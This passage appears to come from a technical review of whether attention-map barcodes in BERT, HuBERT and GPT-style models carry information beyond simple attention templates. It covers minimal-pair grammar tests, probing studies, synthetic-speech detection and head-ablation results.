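If barcodes only re-encode templates, the heads with the most informative barcodes should follow a template, and within each of these heads, the H0 sum should be lower on texts where the template mass is higher. The first prediction is easy to satisfy, because most of BERT's heads favour [CLS] or [SEP] to some extent, so even a head picked at random would probably qualify. The second is a stricter test, but it requires the H0 sum and the template mass of the same head on the same texts, and none of the studies that single out heads reports both.

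A head's attention map must also vary between texts to be informative. If a head puts 95% of every token's attention on the previous token, its H0 mean is nearly the same for every text, so its barcode can't help a classifier, however well the head matches the template.

### Choosing the better of two sentences

The best evidence on single heads comes from minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences where only one is acceptable, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs for each of 67 sentence types in *BLiMP*. Human raters' combined judgements agree with 96.4% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

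Cherniavskii and colleagues used these pairs to test heads without training a classifier. They computed a head's H0 mean for both sentences and chose the sentence with the lower value, or the one with the higher value, depending on the head. The results for BERT were:

| Heads used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The best single head for the whole benchmark, [8; 0] | 75.4% |
| The best head for each grammatical phenomenon | 81.7% |
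| A selected ensemble of heads | 84.3% |
| All 144 heads | 64.8% |

The rule is simple, but it depends on labels. Cherniavskii and colleagues generated up to 100 further labelled pairs for each sentence type and used them to choose the heads and the direction of the rule for each head. With up to 6,700 pairs, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of only about 0.5 points, so chance had little effect on which head was chosen as the best overall. The choice for a single phenomenon is less certain, because some phenomena have only two sentence types and therefore at most 200 pairs. The published scores are the highest of five restarts, so they are slightly optimistic.

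The extra pairs follow the same sentence patterns as the benchmark, so a head that does well on both may have a barcode that reflects these patterns rather than acceptability in general.

A vote of all 144 heads scores only 64.8%, which suggests that most heads contribute little. If every head were right 55% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 89% of the time. The heads must therefore be barely better than guessing on average or make many of the same errors.

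Minimal pairs are a better test of barcodes than CoLA in one way, because the two sentences in many pairs have the same number of words. Sentence length then can't explain the choice between them, unless BERT splits one of the differing words into more pieces than the other.

However, they don't separate topology from templates. As derived earlier, if every token other than [SEP] puts more than half of its attention on [SEP], the H0 mean falls as the [SEP] mass rises. When both sentences have the same number of tokens, choosing the one with the lower H0 mean is then almost the same as choosing the one that sends more attention to [SEP], which can be read from a single column of the map.

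The only alternative to the H0 mean that Cherniavskii and colleagues tried as the rule was representation topology divergence, which measures how much the topologies of two weighted graphs differ. They did not try a template score. The 75.4% therefore shows that one number from one head is informative about grammar, but not that the number has to come from a barcode.

Head [8; 0] may well attend mainly to [SEP]. Its label counts from zero, so it is in the ninth layer, one of the layers where most attention goes to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also found that heads in the same layer tend to behave similarly. This is only circumstantial evidence about one head, but one could easily check it by computing the head's [SEP] mass for the same pairs and counting how often the two rules disagree.

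### Probing one head at a time

Kushnareva and colleagues used SentEval, a collection of tests for linguistic properties, to study what can be predicted about a sentence from each head's features. Each test had 25,000 training sentences. In one test, sentences are sorted into six classes by length, and in another, into seven classes by the depth of the syntax tree (the number of levels of nested phrases). For each head, they trained one logistic regression on the head's output vectors and another on threshold counts and barcodes from its attention map.

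The two kinds of input pointed to different layers:

| Property | Layers where head outputs reveal it | Layers where graph features reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Most heads, especially in layers 1–8 | Layer 1, and fewer heads in layers 2, 4–5 and 9–11 |
| Tree depth | Layers 1–5 | Mostly layers 5–9 |

The length result seems odd because the number of H0 bars gives the number of tokens for every head, so a probe with access to it should succeed in every layer. Kushnareva and colleagues may have used only threshold counts for this test, since they call that group "topological features". Threshold counts would also explain why layer 1 stands out. Some of BERT's earliest heads spread their attention so broadly that hardly any weight exceeds a threshold of 0.1. Every token is then a separate component, so the number of components equals the length of the text.

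Barcodes work best for tree depth in nearly the same layers where [SEP] receives the most attention. Clark and colleagues report that heavy attention to [SEP] starts in layer 5. The barcodes could be reflecting this attention, but they could also be reflecting syntax. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, cites earlier reviews that found much of the syntactic information in the middle layers. The probes did not include template distances, which could have helped decide between the two explanations.

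Kushnareva and colleagues also report that accuracy can fall significantly when graph features are used instead of the heads' own outputs, with sharp drops on most tests of meaning. Some information loss is unavoidable, because a head's output carries information about the words themselves, while its attention map contains only weights.

A barcode also drops syntactic information that the attention map contains. Clark and colleagues trained a parser on word vectors and the weights of all attention heads. It linked 77% of words to the correct grammatical head, compared with 34.5% for the best single attention head. The parser uses the pair of words each weight connects, which the barcode leaves out.

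### Single heads and synthetic voices

The most striking results for individual heads come from speech. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis for Speech Processing*, studied HuBERT, a transformer that takes raw audio as input. It has 144 heads, like BERT, but its tokens are short stretches of sound. They took recordings from one speech synthesiser at a time, added an equal number of real recordings, and measured how well each head's H0 mean separated the two groups. With group means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and spreads $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the separation quality is

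$$SQ=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{\max(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)}$$

For most synthesisers, at least one head had an SQ above 3. A14 was the easiest to detect. A threshold on one head's H0 mean gave an equal error rate of 0.03%, meaning it misclassified 0.03% of the real recordings and 0.03% of the synthetic ones. The hardest was A19, with an equal error rate of 36.5%.

SQ alone doesn't determine these error rates. If both groups had bell-shaped distributions of the same width, A14's SQ of 3.5 would give an error of about 4%, and A19's 1.45 would give about 23%. The actual distributions must have other shapes or unequal widths, so SQ is only a rough guide to how well a head would work as a detector.

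The best head also varied by synthesiser and was usually in the middle or upper layers. So a barcode may identify the peculiarities of one synthesiser without being a general detector of artificial speech. Every pair of human speakers had a head with an SQ above 1, but none reached 3, and the best head for separating male from female voices scored only 0.72. Tulchinskii and colleagues picked each best head from 144 candidates, which could inflate the weaker scores but matters little for a nearly perfect separation.

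For the full classification tasks, they combined barcodes with four features per head that they call algebraic. Three are the average weights on the main diagonal and on the diagonals directly above and below it. These are the masses for the current-token, next-token and previous-token templates, each divided by the number of marked positions. The fourth measures asymmetry and is the total weight above the main diagonal, divided by *n*².

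The barcodes and algebraic features together reached 79.2% accuracy on CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech. HuBERT's internal vectors from all layers, averaged over time, reached 76.3%. But the published comparison has no separate score for either group of attention features, so the gain could come from the diagonal averages. For detecting synthetic speech in general, the attention features had an equal error rate of 2.1%, worse than the internal vectors' 1.5%.

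In one head's barcode for a recording of "I know it", the shortest bars joined sounds within the same phoneme (a single speech sound such as "n"), longer bars joined the phonemes to each other, and the longest attached the silences. Tulchinskii and colleagues saw this tendency in specific heads across many recordings.

This tells us more than the average weight on a diagonal, which doesn't show how the weights differ within and between phonemes, but it may not tell us more than the individual weights along that diagonal. If a head attends mostly to neighbouring stretches of sound, its spanning tree is a chain, and the bars are one minus the link weights between neighbours. Reading those weights in order would show the same breaks between phonemes, and also where in the recording they occur.

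### Matching heads with known roles

Matching these heads to published roles requires care because papers may number layers and heads differently. Cherniavskii and colleagues count both from 0. Clark and colleagues apparently count from 1, since their tables never use 0. Kushnareva and colleagues plot the H0 sums of "layer 9, head 7" for human and machine text but don't say whether they count from 0 or 1.

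| Head | Counted from 1 | Why the topology papers show it | Grammatical role listed by Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| [8; 0] | 9-1 | Best single head on BLiMP | None |
| [1; 11] | 2-12 | Example of attention to the next token | None |
| [9; 9] | 10-10 | Example of attention to [SEP] | None |
| Layer 9, head 7 | 9-7 or 10-8 | H0 sum differs between human and machine text | None |

Converting only part of a label can produce a false match. Counting the head in [8; 0] from 1 but leaving the layer unchanged gives 8-1. Clark and colleagues list that head for clauses that serve as the object of a verb, with 48.8% accuracy compared with 12.4% for the best fixed distance.

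Even a correct conversion of head numbers is reliable only if both studies used the same trained model. Google trained the cased version of BERT, which distinguishes capital letters, separately from the uncased version, so the same number can refer to unrelated heads. Kushnareva and colleagues used the uncased version. The paper by Clark and colleagues mentions it only as a second check, but the example commands on their code page, *attention analysis*, use it. The absence of the topological heads from the list of grammatical roles is therefore weak evidence that they have no such role.

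A later catalogue makes the comparison of roles harder still. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, allowed a head to have several roles at once. They measured how much attention a head gives to the tokens that a role marks, compared with an even spread. If a share *m* of a token's attention goes to *k* marked tokens in a text of *n* tokens, the score is

$$\beta=\frac{m/k}{1/n}=\frac{mn}{k}$$

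A head was assigned a role when its average score over 1,000 texts was significantly above 3. In four fine-tuned models, an average of 73% of heads were delimiter heads, which attend disproportionately to [CLS] or [SEP], and 9% had no role.

The standard is much looser than the conditions under which a barcode reduces to a template score. In a text of 60 tokens with three delimiters, a head needs to give them only 15% of its attention to reach a score of 3, so most heads can be delimiter heads without having star-shaped spanning trees. If 73% of heads are delimiter heads, finding the best topological head among them would be almost no evidence that its barcode re-encodes a template.

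A head's syntactic role also wouldn't be good evidence that its attention goes beyond a simple pattern. On average, 71% of the syntactic heads that Pande and colleagues found were also local, meaning that they favoured tokens at most two positions away. Heads for subjects often favoured following tokens, and heads for direct objects often favoured preceding ones. Pande and colleagues pre-trained their own BERT, so their head numbers can't be matched with those in the topology papers.

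Fine-tuning changes where the signal appears. Pande and colleagues found that attention to [SEP] falls in BERT's last four layers after fine-tuning, while the earlier layers change little. Proskurina and colleagues counted important features per head in fine-tuned English BERT and found that the most useful heads were mostly in the last two layers. Fine-tuning may simply have left the clearest trace of the labels in those heads. The count also included template distances, so a head can rank highly for reasons unrelated to barcodes.

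### Previous-token and induction heads in newer models

Research on GPT-style models has described many head roles more precisely than work on BERT has. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model continue a repeated phrase. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the barcodes of individual heads with their scores for previous-token or induction behaviour.

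The nearest result is in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*. Many of the heads it selects copy from earlier text, much as induction heads do, but its prompt–response score is not the barcode of the whole attention map. *What are you sinking?* counts 120 heads in Llama-3.2-3B that specialise in the first token and 7 in Qwen2.5-7B that mostly specialise in commas, but it gives topological measures only by layer, so these measures cannot be matched with particular heads. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) treats each head's entire map as one point and computes the topology of the resulting points, which describes how similar the heads are to each other.

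The earlier derivations suggest that H0 would do badly at this comparison. If a previous-token head and an induction head in a GPT-style model both put 0.8 of each later token's attention on a single earlier token, their H0 barcodes are identical, like those of the star and the chain. The previous-token template would separate them. If the induction head attended to the first token whenever nothing repeats, its first-token mass would change but its barcode would not.

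### Predicting a label and affecting the output

A head whose barcode sorts sentences well need not help BERT to process them. To measure what a head does, one has to change or remove it and see what happens to the model's answers. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, did this on BLiMP. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, with small added weight matrices, to pick the grammatical sentence from two sentences of the same type. Then they switched heads on and off in many combinations. The value of head *h* is its average effect on accuracy:

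$$\phi_h=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{A\in Q}\big[V(A\cup\{h\})-V(A)\big]$$

Here *V* is the accuracy with a given set of heads switched on, and *Q* is a sample of sets that don't contain *h*. These Shapley values are for the heads themselves, whereas Cherniavskii and colleagues computed theirs for the inputs of a classifier.

For each sentence type, Fekete and Bjerva removed up to ten of the most valuable heads, or 7% of the total. Mean accuracy fell almost linearly with the number of heads removed, and the loss was large by the tenth. These heads therefore affect the tuned models' answers, though the untuned models may use them differently. Related sentence types tended to depend on similar heads.

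Both BLiMP studies could give every head two scores for each of the 67 sentence types, one for how well the head's H0 mean predicts acceptability and one for how much the model's accuracy depends on the head. Correlating the two sets of scores would show whether the topological signal comes from heads that matter for the model's accuracy. The correlation could be low if the signal is mostly attention to [SEP]. If Clark and colleagues are right that heads attend to [SEP] when their function does not apply, a head's barcode could be informative about a sentence precisely when the head contributes little.

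A head can also matter to the model without carrying much topological signal. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their behaviour differs from what the token types in the text would predict. Three induction heads are among the top twenty, while the previous-token heads they depend on are near the bottom. A previous-token head always attends one position back, so its barcode barely changes from text to text and would be of little use to a classifier.
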